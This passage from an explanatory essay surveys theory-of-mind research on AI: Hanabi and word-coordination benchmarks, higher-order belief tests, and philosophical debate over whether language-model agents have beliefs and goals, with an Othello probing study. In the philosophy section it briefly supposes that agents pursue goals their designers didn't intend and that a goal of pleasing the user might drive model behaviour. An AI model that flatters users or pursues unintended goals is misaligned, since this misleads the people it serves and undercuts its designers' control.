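Ramesh and colleagues also changed the partner. Teams of o4-mini alone averaged 11.3 points in the Mycroft setting, and teams of Grok-3-mini alone averaged 14.9. Mixed teams with one Grok-3-mini player scored in between. Specialised Hanabi programs often do much worse with unfamiliar partners, so the mixed teams' scores are some evidence that language models rely less on private conventions. But the two models may have learned the same conventions from similar text.

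Training on rated Hanabi moves also raised a small model's success rate from about 61% to 72% in a different game, in which ten agents guess numbers that must add up to a hidden target. All 17 models in the main comparison date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may now play as well as experienced players.

### Recent benchmarks

Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, designed a game in which the best answer depends on who knows what. Two copies of a model each play someone with a profession. They see the same four words and have to pick the same one without communicating. Suppose they are a baker and a florist, and the words are "dough", "bouquet", "shop" and "night":

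| Who knows the other's profession | Expected choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Both | shop | It fits both professions |
| Only the baker | bouquet | The baker can adapt to the florist, but not the reverse |
| Neither | night | It doesn't depend on either profession |

Of the 14 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice nearly 100% of the time in the first two situations. It performed poorly in the third unless prompted to consider what its partner knew. Most other models succeeded in only about 20% to 30% of games in the second situation, often because the player who knew more didn't account for what the other player didn't know.

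Gemini 3.1 Pro also generated the scenarios, which may have given it an advantage. It was the only leading model in the test, so the results don't show how its main competitors would do. Because both players want to pick the same word, the game can't test whether a model tracks different goals or values.

*Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) tests higher-order theory of mind. With step-by-step prompting in September 2026, GPT-6 Sol answered 59.4% of 1,800 questions correctly, Claude Opus 5.5 59.1%, Gemini 3 Flash 57.7% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 45.6%. A method called HopTrace raised all four to between 70% and 73%. DeepSeek gained 27 points and GPT-6 Sol only 12, so the method may supply a skill that the weaker model lacked. The main runs didn't use extended thinking, and the models might do better with it.

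*EnactToM* (2026) extends this kind of testing to embodied agents, which is closer to what a household robot needs.

### Whether AI agents have beliefs and goals at all

Philosophers disagree about whether AI agents have beliefs. If a program has none, testing whether it attributes beliefs to Ana may seem odd.

Datteri (2023) summarises the philosopher Daniel Dennett's three ways to explain a system's behaviour. Suppose the tea robot stops in the hall. On the physical stance, we might say its battery is flat. On the design stance, we might say its interpreter found no applicable plan. On the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent and say that it believes Ana no longer wants tea.

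For Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance explains its behaviour well enough. As *the intentional stance llms edition* points out, applying this stance to a hammer tells us nothing new, but it may be the best way to make sense of a language model. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* concludes that we should ask how much sense it makes to treat a particular system as an agent, instead of debating whether systems are agents.

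People may adopt this stance too easily. *The Embodied Hijack* (Macrine, 2026) proposes that fluent conversation makes people attribute agency to chatbots, even when they know there is no mind behind the words, because only living agents could converse during human evolution. If this is right, people finding the stance natural is poor evidence for it, and testers should look at how well it predicts behaviour.

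Other critics focus on where an agent's goals come from. In Information Age's *Do AI agents have minds?* (2026), the philosopher Tom Cochrane argues that humans set the goals that drive AI agents, and that any subgoals are meaningless without those goals, just as running past a defender means nothing outside a game of football. Shea takes a milder view in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own* (2026). He thinks AI agents do have purposes, but that these are currently imposed from outside, even when an agent pursues goals its designers didn't intend. He thinks future systems could develop purposes of their own.

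This distinction may matter for how we should treat AI agents, but it matters less for predicting them. The tea robot got its goal from Ana, but anyone who knows the goal can predict that the robot will try the flask when the kettle is missing. The robot can also be right or wrong about what Ana believes, regardless of who gave it goals.

Unstable behaviour is a bigger problem for prediction. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein consider it potentially the most serious objection to attributing beliefs and desires to language models, because a small change in wording can make a model act very differently. One reply is that each conversation involves a separate agent with its own goals. Another is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the differences. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open, although they see coding agents that carry out and revise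 long plans as striking new evidence.

They find stronger evidence that language models represent the world. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello without describing the board or the rules. A second program could then read the state of each square from the network's internal activity, with an error rate of 1.7%. This shows that the network contains the information, but not that it uses it. Researchers can test for use by changing the internal state and checking that the network's predicted moves change to match.

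Such evidence matters directly to representationalism, which holds that having a belief requires an internal state that represents something and plays the right part in producing behaviour. Someone who follows Dennett can use it too because, as *There's no observer-independent fact of the matter* points out, a description in terms of beliefs and goals will predict behaviour in new situations better if it mirrors what causes that behaviour.

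In a BDI agent, a belief is easy to find because a programmer labelled it, though a tester should still check that changing it changes what the agent does. Finding the relevant state in a neural network is harder. In the lunch example, researchers would look for a state that represents the neighbour's concern about money. Weakening that state should make the robot less likely to predict that he will order the pie or take the bus, without changing its information about both prices. This result would be much better evidence that the robot represents his values than a long record of correct lunch predictions.
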